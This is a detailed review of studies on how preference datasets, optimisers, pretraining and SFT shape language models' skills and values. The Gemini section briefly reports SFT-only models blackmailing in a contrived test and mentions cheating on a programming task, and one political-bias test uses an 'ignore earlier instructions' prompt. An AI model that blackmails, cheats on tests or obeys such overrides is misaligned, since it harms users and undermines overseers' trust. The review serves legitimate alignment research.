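Rows can be compared only if they come from the same study and use the same measure. Li's 19.3 points come from one maths test that closely matched the training data, while the 9.5 points for datasets are an average over many skills, so the difference between them doesn't show that the optimiser matters more.

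Only the rows from Ivison and colleagues and from Melikidze and colleagues allow a direct comparison between data and optimiser. In both studies, the data affected the overall average more than the optimiser did. The margin was wide for DPO and PPO on public datasets, but it nearly disappeared when a language model judged chat answers. Both studies also compared optimisers that already work reasonably well, whereas some of the datasets made the model worse than before preference training.

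## What makes one preference dataset better than another?

Preference datasets can differ in the tasks they cover, the strength of the models that wrote the answers, the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and the number of wrong labels. The labels may come from people, a language model or a rule, and the answers may come from the model being trained or from other models. Studies since the 14-dataset comparison have tried to separate the effects of these differences, mostly by training with DPO and measuring success by benchmark scores.

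### Five datasets, one training recipe

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained the same models on five public datasets with fixed DPO settings. Their two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both after identical SFT. They averaged scores over 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
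| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mainly a language model | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | Several public datasets | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | People's ratings | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs inserted on purpose | 50.16 | 58.11 |

TuluDPO also beat the other four on six further models. But it is about 25 times the size of HelpSteer, and each run on the two main models made one pass through the data, so TuluDPO also gave them about 25 times as much training. The table therefore can't show whether HelpSteer did badly because people labelled it, because it is small or because many of its prompts are vague. (A language model rated 35% of them average or worse.)

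The effect of the task mix is easier to see. Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working programs with buggy copies. Training on it raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but cut its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen's coding score rose by a similar amount and its science score did not fall, so the harm from a narrow dataset depends partly on the model.

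Djuhera and colleagues also suggest that the number of examples of a task may matter more than their share of the dataset. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO mix and only 17% of TuluDPO, but TuluDPO has about 45,600 mathematics pairs and the ORPO mix about 12,800. The evidence is mixed, since TuluDPO gave better results on the MATH benchmark but the ORPO mix gave better results on GSM8K for both models.

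*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow et al., 2026) offers a more controlled example. Language models often get a problem wrong that they could otherwise solve when the prompt includes a plausible but mistaken hint. To correct this, the researchers paired a correct answer with the wrong answer the model gave when it followed the hint. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO only on prompts with misleading hints, it resisted those hints slightly better but became much less accurate when a hint was right.

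They then used each pair of answers with four versions of the prompt, in equal numbers: one with no hint, one with a misleading hint, one with a correct hint and one with irrelevant text. Training used the standard DPO loss throughout. For Llama, the share of correct answers that a misleading hint turned wrong fell from 31.5% to 20.6%. For Qwen3 4B, it fell from 35.0% to 16.3%. Neither model lost accuracy on the other three kinds of prompt.

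### How many labels are wrong?

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels by scoring both answers in every pair with a reward model called FsfairX. The chosen answer got the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time in all the datasets except the code pairs.

This check is partly circular because FsfairX was trained on several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains some of UltraFeedback. A disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong. If the labeller and the reward model were each right 85% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 25.5% of pairs, although only 15% of the labels would be wrong.

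Discarding the disputed pairs can help even if the reward model is no more reliable than the labeller. In the same example, both are wrong on the same pair about 2% of the time. Filtering removes a quarter of the data, half of which had correct labels, and leaves a dataset in which only 3% of the labels are wrong. It won't correct a bias that the labeller and reward model share.

When Djuhera and colleagues dropped the disputed pairs, the average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both models. This evidence is less circular because most of the benchmarks compare answers with known solutions or run the code.

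In another test, on a newer dataset called HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps in reward (about 40% of the total) lowered both models' scores on both benchmark collections. Keeping every pair in the order that the reward model agreed with raised all four scores.

More accurate labels don't always help, though. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested a simple rule, which was to label the larger model's answer as better than the smaller model's. On pairs from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the rule's labels matched GPT-4o's judgements 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead produced a policy that averaged 62.9 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. Many of the pairs whose labels changed may have contained answers of similar quality, and a policy learns little from such pairs whichever answer is labelled better.

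### Building a mixture from the best pairs

Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build a dataset, UltraMix. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a task that was not very easy and a chosen answer that the reward model also preferred. From these, they removed pairs whose chosen answers scored in the bottom quarter of the dataset they came from, or in the bottom 80% for code pairs, and deleted duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs, which did only slightly better than TuluDPO overall and worse on coding and instruction following.

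To fix this, they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs with prompts for information or reasoning. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and all eight models scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher when trained on it.

None of the filters achieved this alone. Llama averaged 51.7 when trained on the pooled data filtered only by whether the reward model agreed with the label, compared with 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO. The same filter improved TuluDPO when applied to that dataset alone, so the mix of tasks apparently matters as much as the labels.

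UltraMix is less of a new dataset than it sounds, since 81% of it comes from TuluDPO. The researchers chose the extra pairs after seeing which benchmarks the first version did badly on, then reported the improvement on the same benchmarks. The results on six further models show that the gain isn't limited to one model, but not that it extends to other benchmarks.

### The case for better chosen answers

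A preference pair can improve because its chosen answer gets better or because its rejected answer gets worse. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen answer matters much more. Their theory supposes that the chosen answers to a prompt come from one distribution, π_w, and the rejected answers come independently from another, π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

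π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". DPO makes an answer more likely if it is commoner among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, whether or not people follow the Bradley–Terry model. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the policy simply reproduces the chosen answers. From this, Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become.

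They tested the idea on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. A reward model sorted the answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. With the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen answer from "low" to "best" raised the score on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best answer always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected.

The first of these tests both improves the chosen answer and widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so the researchers also built datasets that separate these two changes. The reward model's scores are negative here, and higher is better.

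| Dataset | Score of chosen answers | Gap to rejected answers | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| The same chosen answers, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Worse chosen answers, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |

Improving the chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points, while widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers raised it by 1.4. However, the AlpacaEval 2 judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model used to define quality. Scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics differed by only 0.7 to 3.1 points between the first and third datasets.

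### The case for weak pairs

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested whether the quality gap between two answers can help a model improve even when SFT on the chosen answer makes it worse. In one experiment, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers cut the average score of the larger Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, since it was copying weaker models. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the score to 64.5.

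In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. DPO had taught the model to add headings, and the data contained no examples of an answer being rejected for having too many.

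In a larger experiment, the researchers trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. They took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as the Tülu model, and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data (the TuluDPO dataset above) raised it to 63.0, although it used answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o.

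The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that learns from two teachers. Both teachers make mistakes, but the better one is closer in direction to the correct classifier, so the difference between them also points towards the correct classifier. Training on this difference improves the student, even if it is already better than both teachers, provided that the teachers' mistakes don't reinforce its own. Random mistakes rarely line up in a space with many dimensions, but this condition is less likely to hold for language models that have learned from similar text, because they may well share mistakes.

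### Do the two findings conflict?

A pair of identical answers gives DPO no training signal, but widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers stops helping after a point. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared 21 pairings of Qwen models and found that the benefit levelled off when the chosen answers were about 0.55 points better on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues likewise gained little by widening gaps that were already large.

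They also agree that very weak chosen answers make a dataset worse. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the chosen answers and a 0.5B model wrote the rejected ones, the Tülu model averaged only 59.3 over 11 benchmarks. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the Tülu model's own, better ones raised that average only a little. In Pan and colleagues' tests, better chosen answers kept helping, but mainly on AlpacaEval 2.

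The main disagreement is over whether a policy can do much better than its chosen answers, and Pan and colleagues' own formula suggests it can. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer half the time, and that 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected answers are good. With β at 1, the best policy gives a good answer 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10 and the best policy gives a good answer 99.97% of the time, far above the 60% in the chosen data. As in the sycophancy example, a small β amplifies a slight preference, whether good or bad.

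A developer who has excellent answers should still use them as the chosen ones, but a developer without them can rely on the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Training can do harm when both answers are strong. The Tülu model got worse when Qwen 2.5 72B supplied the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model supplied the rejected ones. Both answers became less likely during training, even though they were probably better than what the Tülu model would have written itself.

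### Answers from the model in training

Preference data are on-policy if the answers come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. On-policy pairs compare answers the model writes, including its mistakes. Training on pairs the model would never have produced may teach it little about the answers it does write.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of replacing some of the rejected answers with the model's own. When the chosen answers were high-quality, replacing 10% of the rejected answers raised AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered truthfulness from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen answers were low-quality, AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 1.9 points.

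They also studied an extreme case in which the chosen answers stay fixed and every rejected answer comes fresh from the current policy. They prove that, for small β, DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. In experiments, the two methods finished within 2 points of each other on all ten comparisons, though DPO was slightly ahead on nine. On-policy rejected answers therefore don't make up for poor chosen ones, because the policy is largely learning to imitate the chosen answers.

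The chosen answers can be on-policy instead. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the score from 63.9 to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

### Keeping one answer in 29

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, combined on-policy answers with a strict filter. Mistral 7B wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3 8B scored each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could lower each score by up to 0.15 points. The researchers labelled an answer "desirable" if all three scores were at least 7 and "undesirable" if all three were at most 4, provided the scores did not vary too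 much. This filter kept 1,871 of the 54,236 answers.

They then trained Mistral on these single answers with KTO. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o marked. It also gives scores for other optimisers on the filtered answers, where only 742 pairs were available. Mistral scored 7.41 before any of this training.

| Optimiser | Ordinary public data | Filtered answers |
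|---|---|---|
| KTO | 7.25 | 7.50 |
| DPO | 7.08 | 7.35 |
| SimPO | 7.23 | 7.38 |
| ORPO | 7.42 | 7.32 |

The filtered data did better with three of the four optimisers, despite being at least ten times smaller. But most of its advantage came from not making the model worse, since only KTO on the filtered answers clearly beat the untrained model. Other tests were more favourable. Accuracy at following checkable instructions rose from 52.7% to 57.3%, and on 129 new prompts GPT-4o preferred the model's answers 50% of the time and the SimPO model's answers 27% of the time. When Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

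Agreement between the evaluators may not explain the improvement. Removing the limit on variance more than doubled the accepted answers, to 4,297, and lowered the score to 7.24. The increase is odd, because three scores between 7 and 10 can exceed the limit of 2.5 only in extreme combinations such as 7, 7 and 10. Removing the flaw-finder also lowered the score to 7.24, though it added only 172 answers to the set. Yet using a different evaluator changed up to 29% of the selected answers and lowered the score by at most 0.05 points.

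Using less training data doesn't mean using less computing. The whole process took 13.8 hours on an A100 graphics chip, of which training took 0.6. The answers also have to be generated and judged again for each new model.

### Which pairs are worth labelling?

Human labels usually cost much more than generating extra answers. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore suggests generating many answers to each prompt and paying for labels on only the most useful pairs. Four answers give 6 possible pairs, while 20 give 190.

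The Bradley–Terry model gives some idea of what makes a pair useful. If people pick one answer with probability p, each label carries p(1 − p) information about the gap between the two scores. That is 0.25 when people are evenly split and about 0.018 when the gap is 4 points and the better answer wins 98% of the time, so one label on the close pair gives about as much information as 14 on the lopsided one. This is consistent with the finding that DPO needs some gap, because lopsided pairs show clearly which answer is better, while close pairs measure the size of the gap more efficiently if there are enough labels to average out the noise.

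Han and colleagues choose all the pairs before any are labelled, since annotation teams often work in batches. Their criterion favours comparisons that give precise estimates of the parameters that most affect the final policy. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best one. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, their selection method needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

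The proofs assume that all labels reflect the same underlying reward. When labellers want different things, leaving out comparisons to save money can also change the result, as leaving out the B–C comparisons did in the 60–40 example.

### The rules behind curated data

Better data often requires a more explicit specification. For UltraMix, researchers decided what counts as a well-written prompt, which of 12 task categories to track and where to set each cut-off. When training on the first mixture gave poor results on some tasks, they adjusted the mixture and trained again, much as designers of hand-written rewards do.

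The filter that Yao and colleagues used is even closer to a written reward, with three named criteria, a scale, thresholds and a penalty for flaws. It requires a minimum score on every criterion, so an answer can't make up for being false by being concise. This avoids the problem that weighted sums cause in driving rewards. But the filter still has familiar side effects. Mistral's mathematics score on MT-Bench fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and the researchers suspect that the conciseness rule penalised long derivations. Ordinary DPO lowered the score even further, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

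Written rules have an advantage here because someone who suspects the conciseness rule can remove it and train again, while a preference for brevity would be harder to find among thousands of unrecorded judgements. Treating a larger model's answer as better requires no rubric, but it leaves the definition of "better" to whoever trained that model.

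## Where do a trained model's values come from?

Most benchmarks measure skill, so two chatbots with the same scores in mathematics and coding can still answer differently when asked whether to restrict immigration or whether to tell a friend her cake was bad. These differences could come from the base model, the supervised fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs or the optimiser. Researchers who study them treat a model's values as patterns in its output, such as which side its answers usually favour on a political question.

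### Reward models built on different base models

A reward model is meant to represent the preferences of the people who compared the answers, but it starts out as a language model trained on other text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the original model's influence remains after reward training. They compared reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of open models, with others built on Google's Gemma.

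Their method, exhaustive token search, uses a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers pair the question with every token in the reward model's vocabulary and rank the tokens by score. This always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling might miss. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model ranked versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

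Christian and colleagues measured such differences with a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers used ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, to rank 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

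The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing". For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random Llama-based ranking of an agency word as "the best thing" would be higher than a Gemma-based one about 61% of the time.

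The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

The "worst thing" prompts help check whether a reward model gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The results for agency and communion pass this check. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst, which looks more like a bias towards the words than a value.

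### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size might have explained the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the kinds of language models the reward models were built from. They found the same split in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assign to the dictionary's nouns, both before and after instruction tuning.

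They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. DPO's formula for the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), works for any two models. Its weakness is that it can give huge scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers fixed this by weighting each token by its average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%, the score is 0.35 × 1.79, or 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log difference, 6.9, but a score of almost zero. Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with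 model size.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Changing the dataset made little difference, but more data helped, and overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

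That figure doesn't hold for every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap from the others remained after 106,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may also have preserved its biases.

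The method's main limitation is its reliance on one-word answers. This excludes most questions people disagree about, and models can be compared only on words that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers, but that evidence is preliminary. The training experiments tracked only two dimensions of value, so they can't show how much data it would take to remove every inherited bias.

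Christian and colleagues measured rewards, not the behaviour of policies trained on them. In theory, though, the base model can influence a policy through both the reference model and the reward model, since both come from pretrained models. A developer who weakens the KL penalty to reduce the effect of the reference model's biases makes the policy depend more on the reward model's biases.

### Honesty and kindness in trained policies

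In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave policies short scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake. Each scene gives the speaker's true rating, from 1 to 5 stars, and the policy picks a remark from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

A formula from research on human politeness turns these choices into estimates of what the speaker cares about:

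U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf is higher when the listener can work out the true rating from the remark, and U_soc is higher when the remark implies a good rating. U_pre is higher when the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between informing and pleasing, given by a number φ that runs from 0 for pleasing to 1 for informing. In the formula, speakers are more likely to choose remarks with a higher U. The researchers found the weights ω and the value of φ that best fitted each model's choices.

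One study trained eight policies, one for every combination of two starting models (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and two optimisers (DPO and PPO). Qwen gave more weight to information and less to appearances than Llama in every combination. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information compared with HH-RLHF, which raised the weight on pleasing the listener. But the datasets only shifted each model from its starting point and did not make the two converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

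The one clear exception was φ under PPO, where the difference between starting models nearly disappeared. PPO brought φ to about 0.7 in all four of its runs, whereas under DPO φ rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama.

Murthy and colleagues warn that their design may understate the optimiser's influence. They trained for only one pass through the data, and ArmoRM, the reward model for PPO, had already learned from parts of both datasets. ArmoRM is also built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. If every PPO run used it, as the description suggests, the choice of dataset affected those runs only through the prompts and the earlier SFT stage. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of preference data under PPO than under DPO.

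"Base model" is a loose term here, because Alibaba and Meta had already instruction-tuned the two starting models. Some of the lasting difference may therefore come from the companies' SFT and preference data instead of pretraining.

### What later training does to pretrained values

Experiments that change the pretraining text give more direct evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training, meaning SFT and everything after it, weakened the effect but did not remove it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that this work did not test the largest models, training for extended reasoning, or realistic tasks in which a model acts on its own.

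Pretraining can also have effects that appear only after further training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained, from the first token, on text meant to give them a desired character. At the end of pretraining, they scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for ordinary models, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap between the two groups emerged after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

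Whether a model keeps the values it learns early depends on its later training. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training for helpfulness eroded the compassion for animals that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned in an earlier stage, while training on code preserved it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in Olmo 3's internal activity that correspond to character traits were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed these traits but did not erase the directions. Most of the suppression of these traits happened during DPO.

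### SFT data and political stances

In *Value Drifts* (2025, revised 2026), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and sampled five answers to each. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

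The pretrained models first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on either WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a public dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. SFT on WildChat made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, raising the probability by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15.

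Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but their contents match these results. Of the WildChat examples related to the test topics, 72% were neutral, and 62% of a sample of these neutral examples were refusals rather than balanced discussions. In Alpaca, 67% of the related examples were supportive.

### Preference pairs with little contrast

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO. Their table for UltraFeedback shows some sizeable changes in stance, although they describe the changes from this training as minimal or absent. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, and support for immigration rose by 0.18 under SimPO. Under DPO, no stance moved by more than 0.13. These shifts are smaller than WildChat's effect on neutrality, but three of them exceed the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support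 for immigration. Many stances therefore changed less than they did under SFT, but some changed too much for the effect to be called minimal.

They suggest this happens because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. Under Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO, if chosen and rejected answers support immigration equally often, the best policy has the same stance on immigration as the SFT model.

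In theory, a small β should still amplify a slight contrast. If 55% of chosen answers and 45% of rejected ones were supportive, the optimal policy at the β of 0.1 that Bhatia and colleagues used would raise support from 20% to 93%. They saw no shift close to that size, so either training stopped far short of the optimal policy or contrasts on different prompts pushed the model in different directions.

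### Preference pairs with opposed stances

To separate the effect of the data from that of the optimiser, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset from 9,453 prompts in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For each prompt, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always the rejected one.

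The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The first two rows show the change in the probability of support, and the last two show the change in the probability of opposition.

| Chosen answers | Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Immigration | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Supportive | Average of 11 topics | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Opposed | Immigration | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
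| Opposed | Average of 11 topics | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

With the same pairs, DPO changed the model's stances a lot, SimPO changed them only towards support, and PPO hardly changed them. The choice of optimiser therefore matters a great deal once the data contain a contrast to learn from. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens the SFT model's existing stances more than it reverses them. The averages for the Llama model don't support this, since DPO moved it slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

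Which feature of the optimisers caused the difference is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow somewhat larger shifts. But DPO is designed to optimise the same KL-penalised objective, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. They also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. Each rate followed published advice, so the comparison between standard recipes is fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss functions.

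PPO's stability also depended on which model it started from. When training began from the Alpaca model and the chosen answers expressed opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.27 for DPO. The published tables list identical shifts for Llama and Qwen in this test, probably because of a copying error, so the figures may apply to only one of them. Even so, they show that PPO does not always leave a model's stances unchanged.

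### The order of training stages

Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the data more precisely in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

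Three pretrained models went through SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO, like SGRPO, reinforces sampled answers that score above their group's average. The researchers then calculated

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's majority answer. If 70% of the training answers come from Democrats and the agreement score is 0.9, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

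Every training path amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered in different wording, and the amount depended more on the path than on the base model. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least. Liu and colleagues suggest that when most of a model's sampled answers agree, their rewards barely differ, which gives GRPO little training signal, whereas DPO doesn't depend on the variety of the model's own answers. Amplification was also weaker when models reasoned before answering.

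SFT, DPO and GRPO differed in how easily they could undo an existing preference. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought a partisan Llama model back to agreeing equally with both sides, whatever its starting position. After DPO on balanced data, models stayed close to their original preference, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to equal agreement. Some models trained with GRPO did not return to equal agreement with any data mixture tested.

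A model's training history can matter even when its current answers don't reveal it. In one test, the prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other group's answer. Among models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, those that had favoured them from the first stage switched on 14% of questions, while those that had started out neutral switched on 39%.

These preferences also spread through data unrelated to politics. Liu and colleagues had models with political leanings answer mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' leanings, even when the two came from different model families.

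### The Gemini experiments

In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal update from June 2026, Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own SFT data. It then compared these SFT-only models with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

The tests compared the released version of Gemini with a version trained only through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two behaved very similarly in all of these comparisons, and the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour.

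The team did not expect this result and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. Readers pointed out that the post includes no test of the models before SFT, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the result would reflect one company's training rather than the limits of reinforcement learning.

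### Why filtering SFT data often fails

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that when SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly badly. To find out why, the team studied three behaviours of SFT-only Gemini: distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, refusal to believe that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

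In one experiment, the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash was trained on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. The date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers or answers from two Chinese models. Both behaviors therefore came mostly from the answers, not from the prompts or pretraining. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, and the model that wrote the answers made little difference.

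The team next looked for the examples responsible. Dates came up in the answers to 734 of the prompts. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and swapping the two models' answers removed it. But when the team deleted the 734 prompts and used Gemini's answers for the rest, the confusion remained. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

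Deleting examples leaves the model with no guidance on those prompts, and it apparently responds to them in ways consistent with the rest of its training. Replacing the examples gives the model a different answer to learn. The team can't yet say whether the remaining examples contain traces of the behaviour too mild for a filter to catch, or whether the model infers a whole character from those examples. Either explanation gives developers a reason to write better answers rather than delete bad ones.

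### How far do the studies agree?

The studies measured different things, and each could detect only the influence of what it varied.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Largest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Base model, preference data | Rewards for single words | Base model, unless there was enough preference data |
| Murthy and colleagues | Starting model, dataset, optimiser | Balance of honesty and kindness | Starting model |
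| Bhatia and colleagues | SFT data, preference data, optimiser | Stances on public issues | SFT data, or DPO with opposed pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixture of opinions, training path, base model | Amplification of group opinions | Training path |
| Google DeepMind | Training stages, source of SFT answers | Safety-related behaviour | Pretraining and SFT together |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how directly the training data covered the values being tested. Ordinary preference pairs rarely involve a choice between freedom and love, so a reward model's scores for those words depend heavily on its base model. Liu and colleagues trained on explicit answers to the questions they later tested, so the base model had less influence. Bhatia and colleagues used both kinds of data with the same optimisers, and DPO changed the model's stances much more when the two responses in a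 pair expressed different stances.

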